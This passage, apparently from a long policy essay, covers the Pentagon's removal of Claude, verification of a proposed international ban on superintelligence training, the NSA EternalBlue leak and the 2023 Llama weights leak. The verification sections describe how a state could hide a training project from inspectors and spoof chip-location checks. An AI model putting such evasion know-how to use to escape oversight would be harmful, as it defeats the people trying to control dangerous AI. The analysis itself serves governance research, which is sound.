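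The replacement needed approval too. Classified networks are separate from the internet, so a supplier has to install its model inside them, and the military has to test both the model and the system around it. One contractor told Military Times that recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one, at least twice as long as the whole phase-out. Few alternatives were approved at first. By 1 May, two months after the order, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

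Some people also delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to commit to another supplier or remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. These bets were reasonable. Michael was still exchanging drafts with Amodei after the designation, a judge suspended part of the order within a month, and Trump received Amodei at the White House twice shortly before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

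Not everyone resisted. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that some were using Excel to do by hand the searches they had previously given to Claude. The people who gave these accounts spoke anonymously three weeks after the order, and many liked the product, so their accounts are better evidence of attitudes in March than of what delayed the work in August. But the technical obstacles would have existed even if everyone had wanted to comply. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made quick removal difficult.

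Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. Using several models should make it easier to drop one, provided engineers build each workflow to run on more than one model. But an authority that wanted to stop them all would have more copies and suppliers to track.

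### After the deadline

The six-month phase-out in Hegseth's post ended on 27 August, and the 180-day phase-out in the removal order ended on about 1 September. Claude could still be used during these periods, but later use violated the order unless an exemption or a new deadline allowed it.

The Pentagon admitted that it was late. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He did not explain what the percentage measured, which could be systems, users or the amount of work, and the last tenth could include the most important uses. If the figure is roughly right, the Pentagon moved much faster than Saunders had expected. The law-firm article in Mondaq also gives 30 September as the department's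 deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities, so the department seems to have given itself about another month.

On Monday 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC, in reply to a question, that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Several people, including former defence officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI, had already told the BBC that Claude was still in wide use. They said the department had been using it as recently as the week before, for research, analysis and intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. The BBC could not establish why the phase-out had overrun.

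The sources' account and the Pentagon's may both be true. "The week before" ran from 28 September to 4 October, which included the new deadline. Staff could have used Claude on the Monday, while it was still allowed, and lost access on the Wednesday. Some units might also have had exemptions. Nothing published shows that anyone hid their use of Claude from Hegseth, and Michael had said openly that part of the work remained.

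The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. Michael said on 10 September that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved to other models "months ago". But the BBC's sources stressed Claude's use in Maven and described it as embedded there, and Kahn gave that integration as a reason removal had taken until October. The report in MyJoyOnline does not date each use, so the sources may have been describing Maven as it was earlier in the year. Michael was better placed to know the overall state of the work, but he also had more reason to present it as finished. The published evidence does not show which account is right.

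### What outsiders could check

Anthropic cannot see what happens on military networks, so it cannot verify that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. Its sales records might show that a customer had stopped paying, but copies could still be in use. An Anthropic spokesman declined to comment on the Pentagon's statement.

Contractors' certificates are only partial evidence, for the reasons Turner gave. Contractors also do not have to remove Anthropic's products or certify anything until a contracting officer directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq. Palantir and the companies that run the classified cloud could probably answer the question from their logs, which should record any request to a model, but their contracts and secrecy rules would normally prevent them from publishing them.

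The congressional committees could demand the logs and a list of exemptions, and the Pentagon's inspector general could audit the removal. Either could check in secret and publish only the result. Neither had published such a check when the Pentagon made its announcement. Everyone else had only the one-sentence statement from a spokesperson that MeriTalk also received, and anonymous sources who had contradicted the department's earlier account.

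The sentence also leaves open what happened to the stored copies, from which staff could restart Claude without Anthropic's knowledge. An inspector would therefore need to confirm that nobody was running the copies and that they had been deleted, including the backups.

It is also unclear whether the sentence covers Mythos. Judge Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees had used Mythos models throughout the dispute. In May, Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Taken literally, the October statement means that the agency has also stopped using Mythos, but officials have not publicly confirmed this.

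On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply-chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do. A plain "no" would have matched his department's October statement, but this answer is narrower and leaves room for other uses. He was speaking off the cuff, so the difference may mean nothing.

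## Could a state hide an AI project it had agreed to stop?

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty against developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Two years later it created Biopreparat, an officially civilian agency that did much of its work for the military. Biopreparat grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 staff in research institutes, pilot plants and factories, and its scientists engineered microbes to resist antibiotics. The Soviet Union violated the convention from the time it took effect in March 1975 until the country broke up more than 16 years later. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

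Many of the buildings were visible to satellites, but the state was able to hide the purpose of the work because the fermenters and dryers that make vaccines or pesticides can also make weapons.

The first strong sign came in the spring of 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a breach of the convention, which gave them no right to send inspectors. They could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Kanatzhan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, confirmed Pasechnik's account after leaving for the United States in 1992.

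A right to inspect would have made the deception harder, though perhaps not impossible. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites by agreement, and they knew where to go largely because of Pasechnik. Their hosts had prepared for the visit and denied any weapons work, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive. The Biological Weapons Convention banned all biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union probably would not have signed it in 1972 if it had required them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that negotiators on a nuclear test ban had faced the same obstacle nine years earlier and left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checks.

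A state hiding an AI project would have some of the same advantages. A data centre that trains a forbidden model looks like one that runs permitted models. Foreign governments would also know less than the US Congress did in 2003, when it banned Total Information Awareness but exempted parts of it.

### What inspectors would have to check

Verification means checking, without relying on trust, that a party is doing what it agreed to do. The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which believes that AI far smarter than humans would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs of more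 than 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications) and monitor those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so some existing models already exceed the proposed limit.

The draft also bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 500 trillion useful operations a second, roughly half its theoretical maximum, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The limit would therefore work well if inspectors could enforce it.

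Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must check both that declared data centres are doing what their operators claim and that nobody has undeclared ones. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Its proposal is less demanding than MIRI's draft because it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

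### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on the discovery of secret buildings. Few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced ones, three firms produce the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it to a data centre and return later to check that it is still there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also proposes asking the owner, at short notice, to send back chips chosen at random. An owner who has secretly passed them on would struggle to comply.

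This should catch most diversion of new chips, but it does little about chips sold before the counting began. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling, which some allege in the case of the Chinese model Kimi K3, makes such records less reliable.

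Inspectors also cannot locate chips from the owner's name alone. Epoch has identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked just for large sites.

### Looking for the building

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one study of sites that nobody was trying to hide, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test images but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tried to hide a site, outsiders could not rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

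The table combines their descriptions with the time each site would need to break MIRI's limit, again assuming 500 trillion useful operations a second per chip.

| H100s or equivalent | Approximate power | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | A very large cooling plant | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | 2 days |
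| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months |

So a site too small for satellites to recognise could break the limit in about three weeks, but it could not quickly produce a frontier model. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s for at least 54 days. The same work would take 1,000 chips almost two and a half years. Satellites are therefore much better at deterring a secret frontier project than at enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's.

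They also can't show what the computers are doing. In 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it.

Electricity use could also help reveal a secret project, but a site with 100,000 AI chips would not stand out by size alone. Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The site would then draw 140 MW. Published estimates for 100,000 H100s are similar: Scher and Thiergart give about 130 MW, and Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give about 150 MW. A 140 MW site would be a big customer for any electricity company, but the largest known AI data centres use close to a gigawatt, nearly seven times as much, and some American cryptocurrency mines use up to 500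 MW.

Utility records could narrow the search because AI chips use power at a steady rate day and night, unlike offices and shops. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power steadily. The records belong to the utilities, so a foreign inspector needs the host country's cooperation to read them. A state could also avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

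A private power supply would not hide a data centre's heat, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Infrared cameras on satellites may detect a building that stays at nearly the same temperature all day. Teague and colleagues considered putting the chips on the seabed, and found that the sea would disperse the heat so well that thermal cameras would probably miss it, except in shallow, calm water. But the construction would be conspicuous, because it needs submarine-style hulls and specialised cable ships, and there are only about 60 such ships in the world. Repairs would be harder still, because Meta's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults require someone to unplug or clean a part. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build underground or disguise the data centre as a factory.

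Power use will also become a weaker clue. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If that continued, a site could do the same work as the 140 MW site with about 34 MW after three years and 8 MW after six. The state would need new chips to benefit, which is another reason to count chips.

### Going inside

Inspectors who enter a data centre can count the chips, install cameras and check that nothing leaves, mostly with existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but notes that it takes a lot of labour and is not continuous. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would at first have ongoing access to the chips.

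Routine inspections do not find undeclared sites, so inspectors also need the right to go wherever they suspect a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no country has ever demanded one. Such inspections also depend on information from elsewhere, because inspectors need some reason to choose one warehouse over another.

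Devices in or beside the chips could help inspectors. One kind would show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. Other devices would stop a chip unless the inspectors renewed its licence, or log what it computes. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of a declared training run on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results with the log.

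The weakness is that the inspected state holds the chips. If its engineers extract a chip's secret key, another machine can answer from the declared location while the chip works somewhere else. Older chips may lack the necessary features. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get around devices on or beside the chips until engineers have done much more research and testing. Even perfect devices would monitor only the chips fitted with them.

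### People who know

The most important evidence against Biopreparat came from people, and several of the AI proposals also rely on people to report violations. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't detect, such as the purpose of a data centre or the existence of a small one. Intelligence agencies can look for the same information by recruiting spies, intercepting messages and tracing payments for chips. Inspectors could also interview researchers and compare their accounts.

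Nobody can say how often whistleblowers would expose a secret project. Baker and colleagues write that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff, yet Pasechnik defected about 14 years after the convention took effect. Most employees probably knew little beyond their own jobs, and few could travel abroad. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred people, so fewer could defect, though a larger share would understand what they were building. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research, which would further reduce the number of human witnesses.

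### The odds of being caught

Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the overall chance of finding a hidden project, partly because intelligence agencies keep their abilities secret. A hypothetical example can still show how several imperfect detection methods combine.

As a second illustration, suppose that in any year satellites have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a project, chip accounting 15 per cent and whistleblowers 10 per cent. If the three are independent, the probability that the project goes undetected for a year is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.612. The chance of detection is therefore about 39 per cent in one year and about 77 per cent over three years (1 − 0.612³).

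The methods would probably not be independent, because a state that is good at defeating one is likely to be good at defeating the others. It might put the chips underground with their own generator, buy them through front companies and forbid the staff to travel. Suppose half of all cheating states are so careful that no method works against them, while each method works twice as well against the other half, with yearly chances of 40, 30 and 20 per cent. The averages are still 20, 15 and 10 per cent, but the overall chance of detection falls to 33 per cent in one year and 48 per cent in three, and it cannot exceed 50 per cent however long the search lasts. Baker and colleagues call their layers only "largely" independent, and the remaining dependence could greatly reduce the chance of detection.

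A modest chance of detection may still deter a state. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. At a 77 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be about 1.3 times the gain, and at 48 per cent about twice. The post also points out that a secret violator has to evade every detection method every time. This argument is convincing for ordinary gains, but weaker if a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others, because it may then think that no penalty would outweigh the gain.

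The penalty also depends on what other governments do with the evidence. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Moscow, and the programme continued for about two years after his disclosures.

### Objections and replies

Critics of these proposals can argue that any limit on computing power will become obsolete, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. A dangerous project may eventually fit into a site that nobody can recognise. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several distant sites. Koopmanschap and Barten accept much of this. They think the search for hidden sites would fail first as the threshold fell, while inspectors could still track new chips and monitor known ones.

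MIRI proposes restricting research into better methods as well. Scher acknowledges that this is difficult to enforce with hardware checks. He cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them required less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. But he argues that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers still need big computers to find out which are useful. He also guesses that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. A cut that large seems more plausible for companies and universities than for a secret government laboratory, whose staff would have little reason to fear prosecution by their own state.

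The million or so untraced chips are a more immediate problem, since they could in theory supply ten projects of 100,000 chips each. But many probably belong to small firms, and no single government is likely to control them all. Countries would also have to declare their chips when they joined the agreement. If inspectors tracked every new chip after that, a secret stock could not grow, so the sooner countries began counting, the smaller it would be. Some of its chips would break down, and the rest would fall behind newer models. Better training methods would make the surviving chips more useful, though, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

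Many governments would object most to the inspections. A rival's inspector with access to a data centre might steal model weights or learn about military work. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. They propose using devices that both sides have examined to confirm that a training run was permitted, without revealing the model or the data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until such devices exist, governments would have to admit inspectors they do not trust or rely on weaker evidence gathered from outside.

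Together, the proposals make a reasonable case that a state could not count on keeping a frontier project of 100,000 chips hidden for several years, but they do not show that anyone could find a project of 1,000 chips unless an insider revealed it.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which would have to lead such an agreement, began a formal dialogue on AI in the autumn of 2026. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the dialogue, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents, at their summit in Washington in late September. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, noted that the two sides had not made clear which incidents would count or what information they would share.

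In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would be able to warn each other promptly of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested the two countries' talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

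The published terms set no limit on training, so there is nothing yet to verify, and they include no verification measures such as chip counts or inspections. The incident channel would depend on each government to report its own accidents. Even that may take time. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

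## The stolen NSA hacking tools, 2016–2017

In August 2016, unknown people began publishing hacking tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built in secret. The tools were conventional programs for breaking into computers, not AI. The case is relevant here because a state lost control of powerful software, which others then used against hospitals and companies around the world. Enough time has also passed to see which responses worked.

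The most important tool was EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files within an organisation. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report based partly on interviews with former NSA employees. One of them called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Early versions often crashed the target's computer, which could have exposed the operation, so the NSA's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret.

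### From the first release to NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted samples of the tools online and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It is still unclear how the group got them. Former officials told the Post that the tools were identical to some that Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency, but this does not establish that the Shadow Brokers got their copies from him.

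The release set off a debate in the Obama administration. A former senior official said the tools had by then lost some of their intelligence value, so the government decided that the NSA would warn the companies whose products the tools attacked. The date of the warning to Microsoft is not public. On 14 March 2017, seven months after the first release of the tools, Microsoft issued a patch to correct the faulty code.

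On 14 April (CERT-EU, 2019), the Shadow Brokers published a large bundle of tools that included EternalBlue. EternalBlue was a finished tool that even a novice could use, whereas an attacker with only a description of the flaw it exploited would still have had a lot of skilled work to do.

WannaCry followed four weeks later, on 12 May. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that spread the ransomware automatically from one computer to the next. The US government blamed North Korea in December. In the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said that victims who paid did not get their computers unlocked.

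Estimates of the damage differ. The British National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) gives more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) gives more than 300,000 in 150 countries. Bossert wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the attack had "cost billions", as quoted in Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber* (2017), but that figure is too vague to check.

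The auditors found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS). It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 had mostly shut down systems as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that about 19,500 were cancelled in total. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients and said they had paid no ransom. When the auditors reported that October, the health department did not know how much the disruption had cost.

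The NotPetya attack in June was more destructive. The attackers first spread it through an update to accounting software widely used in Ukraine, and it then reached the networks of international companies. In February 2018 the British and US governments attributed it to the Russian military. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, and cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. The White House put the damage at billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas. A description of Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm* on a University of York website gives the most specific total, $10 billion. The NSA's tool, EternalBlue, did not cause all of that damage, because NotPetya also spread using passwords it found in the memory of infected computers.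 Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much damage it would have done without EternalBlue.

### An earlier user

The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to obtain NSA tools. *Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the security company Symantec, said that an espionage group had been using a variant of one of the tools since 31 March 2016. That was more than four months before the Shadow Brokers' first release and over a year before they published that tool. CERT-EU describes the group, which Symantec calls Buckeye, as Chinese.

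The tool was DoublePulsar, which gives an intruder a hidden way back into a computer. Buckeye first used it against a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, against an educational institution in Belgium. Buckeye installed DoublePulsar with its own exploit, which relied on two Windows flaws then unknown to Microsoft. Two of the NSA's exploits also used one of these flaws, which Microsoft fixed in March 2017. Microsoft fixed the other flaw two years later, after Symantec found it.

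Symantec could not establish how Buckeye had obtained the tool. It suggested that the group might have recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and built its own version from the recording. Based on the technical evidence, the company considered a leak by an insider or a break-in at a poorly protected NSA server less likely. For example, Buckeye never used the NSA program that managed the tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them. If Symantec's first explanation is right, the NSA lost control of DoublePulsar by using it, and tighter security at the agency's headquarters would not have prevented the loss.

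Buckeye seemed to stop work in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But someone kept using its exploit and its version of DoublePulsar until at least September 2018. The public learned of all this three years after the first attack, and there is no public information on whether the NSA knew sooner.

### Patching instead of recovery

By April 2017 anyone could download the tools, so they could not be recovered, and arresting the thieves would not have deleted the copies. The tools could only be contained by making them useless, which was possible because an exploit depends on a particular mistake in the software it attacks. EternalBlue sent Windows a message that faulty code mishandled, which gave the attacker control of the machine. Microsoft's patch corrected the code, so EternalBlue no longer worked against patched computers.

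A patched machine was safe from EternalBlue, and so from the way WannaCry spread. But NotPetya could still reach it with a password from an unpatched computer on the same network, as the trade publication SmarterMSP points out. A patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

The larger problem was that Microsoft could not make every owner install the patch. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch came out. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which the patch covered. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but nobody checked whether trusts had acted on them, and the agency had no power to make them do so. It had assessed the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

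Other machines were harder to fix. About 5 per cent of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, a 2001 version that Microsoft no longer supported. XP was built into some equipment, such as MRI scanners, which the manufacturers maintained and hospitals could not update themselves. Trusts could have protected these machines by isolating them from the rest of the network, though staff might then have had to carry results by hand. Microsoft released a patch for XP only after the attack had begun. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, partly blamed the US government because no senior official had told the public how serious this flaw was.

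Patching went much faster once the attack had disrupted hospitals. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, two days after the attack began, 44 per cent of GP practices in England had applied the necessary patches.

By then a piece of luck had limited the damage. Before it locked a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. On the evening of 12 May Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address, and copies of WannaCry that received an answer from it stopped locking files. IELR Blog (2017) reports that he found this "kill-switch" inadvertently. It gave owners time to patch their computers, though it did not remove WannaCry from infected machines or close the flaw. Between 15 May and mid-September, computers at another 92 NHS organisations tried to contact the address, and some of these were probably infected machines that would otherwise have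 locked. Bossert warned in December that "next time, we're not going to get so lucky". Registering the address had worked only because of the way the attackers had written their program.

### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in common software can use it to spy, or it can tell the manufacturer, whose fix would protect everyone who uses the product but soon end the flaw's use for spying. For years the NSA made this choice internally. In the spring of 2014, the Obama administration gave other agencies a say through the new Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The NSA was already using EternalBlue by then, and it is not clear whether the other agencies reviewed it before the theft.

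Under the process, an agency submits each newly discovered flaw that is not yet public. A board of officials from several departments then weighs defence, intelligence, law enforcement, business and diplomatic interests. The board can tell the manufacturer or restrict knowledge of the flaw for a time. The NSA runs the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, although the agency is among those with the most to gain from secrecy.

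WannaCry brought heavy criticism of how the government had used this discretion. Two days after the attack, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the loss to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he called for an international rule requiring governments to report flaws to manufacturers rather than stockpile them. Smith had an interest in shifting blame away from Microsoft, whose product had the flaw, but he also accepted that the company had "the first responsibility". The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities* argued that if the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, users would have had much more time to update. That seems right, and the benefit might have been even larger, because Microsoft was still supporting Windows XP then.

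Past and present officials answered that the NSA could not do its work without such tools. Keith Alexander, its director until 2014, said the government reported about 90 per cent of the flaws it found. That rate is only partly reassuring, because WannaCry relied on a single flaw from the other 10 per cent.

The White House formally replied on 15 November 2017 by publishing the charter of the process. The charter named the departments involved, required officials to regularly reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret, and promised annual figures. New America's Open Technology Institute, which had campaigned to reform the process, welcomed the release in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). Rob Joyce, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, defended the policy in a statement reprinted by Sauter (2017) in *Document*. He called immediate disclosure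 of every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because rivals would keep collecting their own, and denied that the government held "massive stockpiles". He also argued that disclosure would probably not close the holes that adversaries use, since nobody can see which flaws they have found.

Symantec's later finding weakens that last argument. The NSA's tools used one of the same flaws that Buckeye exploited in 2016, so disclosing it earlier would have closed a hole that an adversary was using. If Buckeye learned of the flaw from an NSA attack, the agency's own operations had exposed it. Officials deciding whether to keep a flaw secret therefore have to consider how often they will use it and against whom, as well as how likely a rival is to find it independently.

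### How far the comparison with AI goes

Model weights, like the NSA's tools, are easy to copy. The NSA still had its tools after the theft, and it got its clearest warning only when the thieves chose to publish them. Thieves who kept quiet might have used the tools for years, as Buckeye's history suggests. An AI developer could similarly go on serving customers without knowing that someone else had a copy of its model.

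A theft can also harm people who had no part in building or guarding the software. The United States largely escaped WannaCry, partly because the military and many other institutions had updated especially vulnerable software since the NSA began using EternalBlue. The attacks harmed patients in England and businesses in Ukraine, who had no say in whether the agency should keep the flaw secret. Similarly, when an AI developer decides how well to protect its model weights, much of the damage from a theft could fall on others.

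Microsoft could defeat EternalBlue by correcting the one set of mistakes it exploited, whereas a general AI model that is good at hacking can look for new flaws and remains dangerous after a manufacturer fixes the first one it finds. Defenders can search for flaws with their own models, but they would then need owners to install a stream of patches, and many NHS trusts had not installed the EternalBlue patch two months after its release. However, a thief would need data-centre chips to run a frontier model, while EternalBlue ran on an ordinary computer.

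## The leak of Meta's Llama weights, 2023

In 2023 Meta lost control of a set of AI models that people could run without a data centre. On 24 February it announced Llama, a family of four language models, and invited researchers to apply for the weights. It considered applications from people in universities, governments and civil society case by case. CyberScoop reported that Meta described the release as "further democratizing access" to AI research. Google and OpenAI kept the weights of their newest models private, but Meta gave successful applicants copies and relied on licence terms to stop them sharing the files.

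On 3 March a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to the weights. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others. This means there is no central server to shut down, and each new download makes the files easier to get. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to Llama's official page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

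### From data centre to laptop

*Runaway LLaMA* gives the sizes of the four models as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or weights. At the usual two bytes per weight, the models take up about 14, 26, 66 and 130 gigabytes.

Running the models took more effort at first. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a post from the day after the leak by a user who had loaded the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. Only the most expensive gaming cards had that much. The largest model needed at least two data-centre chips.

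On 10 March, about a week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran Llama on an ordinary processor. It stored each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which shrank the smallest model to about 4 gigabytes. People were soon running that model on MacBooks, without the expensive chips it had needed before.

All four models were weak by the standards of 2026. They continued whatever text a user typed and often failed to follow instructions. GPT-4, which OpenAI released eleven days after the leak, was far more capable.

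### Takedown requests

Meta tried to limit the spread of the weights with takedown requests. Under US copyright law, a company can ask a website to remove material that infringes its copyright, and websites usually comply because doing so protects them from liability for what their users upload.

Hugging Face received such requests. In *Legal issue(s)*, its employee osanseviero told the owner of a page that Meta wanted it removed and asked both sides to discuss the matter in public. osanseviero also linked to a discussion on another user's Llama page. Someone later replied that the link was dead, probably because that page was already gone.

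On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice about a project called llama-dl, which many GitHub users had copied to their own accounts. In the notice, Meta (2023) claimed that all or most of the copies also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. But llama-dl was only a short script that downloaded the weights from somewhere else, so removing it did not remove the weights.

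A takedown request works only if the host can be identified and will comply. That was true of Hugging Face and GitHub, but not of the thousands of people sharing the files from home. Meta could perhaps have traced some of them through their internet addresses, but it had no way to find people who had finished downloading and stopped sharing, and any remaining copy could be shared again. The legal basis for the requests was also uncertain, because US copyright protects works by human authors and it was unclear whether model weights, which a computer sets automatically during training, qualify.

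### One model becomes many

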